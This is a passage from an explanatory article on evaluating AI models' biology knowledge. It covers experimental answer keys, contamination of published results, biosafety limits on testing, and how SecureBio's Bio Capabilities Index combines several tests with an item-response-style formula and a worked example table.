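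Grading answers with a program removes most of the disagreement over them, but models can still reach the maximum score, as they already have on two of the three tasks. Liu and colleagues can make the tasks harder without finding rarer experts, as long as they can write a program that identifies good solutions.

### What experiments can't settle

Experiments are a slow way to establish the right answers. Growing cells or viruses can take weeks, and new models arrive every few months. Experiments are also noisy, so a careful tester would run each one more than once. If a single run gives the right answer 90% of the time, an answer key based on single runs would be wrong on 10% of the questions, while one based on the majority of three independent runs would be wrong on about 3%. Running each experiment three times also triples the laboratory work. Even SciPredict, which used other people's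 experiments, took 7,380 hours of expert time and $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per question.

Another weakness of published results is that models can have access to them. Sehwag and colleagues switched off web search during the test so that a model couldn't look up the paper, but that doesn't help with models trained later. Developers have probably trained models on many of the 2025 papers by now, so a high score on those questions could mean that a model has memorized the results. The test makers would need new questions for each generation of models, or unpublished results, as CASP uses.

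In a small example of testing with unpublished work, a SecureBio expert described some samples and a research aim to GPT-5.5 and asked for a series of experiments. The model's plan largely matched a study that scientists had already carried out but not published. The model also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. The figures are a fair test because they check the model's interpretation against experimental results it couldn't have read about. The plan is a weaker test because it measures agreement with the scientists' choices, and a better plan would have matched less well.

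Safety sets a harder limit in this field, because some of the most important questions are about whether a change would make a virus more dangerous, and nobody should make the virus to find out. Donoughe writes that people have traditionally made new technology safe through trial and error, but that a single mistake with an engineered pathogen could now do too much harm. Testers can use harmless organisms, but then, as with WMDP, the question is how well skill on the safe version carries over to the dangerous one. An experiment can't safely answer that question directly.

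Donoughe also accepts that his proposal doesn't work for new ideas, judgements, research directions or theories. He thinks these include the most consequential science, but the test of their value is usually "far off and diffuse". If a model suggests a new approach to a disease, it may take ten years to learn whether the idea was good, and by then many other people will have contributed to the outcome.

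For these abilities, testers still have to rely on experts' opinions. SecureBio's staff concluded from their conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol that it would help experts considerably, but that people still had to make up for its limited judgement. Laurent and colleagues likewise chose abilities that are easy to measure, and say that many outcomes of real research are hard or impossible to verify. So far, the only way to show that a model's scientific judgement is better than its assessors' is to follow its advice and wait for the results.

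### One scale for several tests

Because models keep reaching near-maximum scores on tests, a single test can't measure progress for long. SecureBio's public dashboard therefore includes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines results from several tests into one number for each model. The index uses the same method as one that Epoch AI publishes for AI models in general.

The method is a close relative of item response theory, with whole tests in place of single questions. In its basic form, it assumes that

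Score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link the tests. For example, if some models took both WMDP and World Class Biology, their scores show how much harder the second test is.

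The table below shows how four imaginary models would score on an easy test (D = 0) and a hard one (D = 3), with a = 1. In the last column, the answer key is wrong on 15% of the easy test's questions, and the models never give those wrong answers.

| Capability C | Easy test | Hard test | Easy test, 15% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 74.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 84.8% |
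| 8 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 85.0% |

Going from a capability of 4 to 6 adds 22 points on the hard test and less than two on the easy one, so nearly all the information about that improvement comes from the hard test. Without it, the index would depend on differences of a point or two, which chance or a few bad questions could easily produce. SecureBio's index also relies on a harder test. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scores changed by about nine points on World Class Biology and about two on VCT, so the harder test probably accounted for most of the change in the index.

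Wrong answer keys distort capability estimates more than a lack of headroom does. The basic formula would treat the last column as ordinary scores, so it would estimate capabilities of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.7 for the models whose capabilities are actually 4, 6 and 8. Progress would seem to have stopped while the models were still improving fast. A version of the formula with a lower ceiling for each test would correct this, but SecureBio would need to know the keys' error rates to set the ceilings.

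Combining tests also can't remove a mistake that all of them share. If several of SecureBio's tests draw on the same community of biologists, a model that has learned that community's misconceptions scores slightly higher on each, and the index adds up those gains. Results from tests like BioMysteryBench would help, because they give no credit for matching expert opinion. SecureBio also plans to use the dashboard to detect when scores on a test have reached their ceiling, and it will need a replacement ready before that happens on the last hard test.
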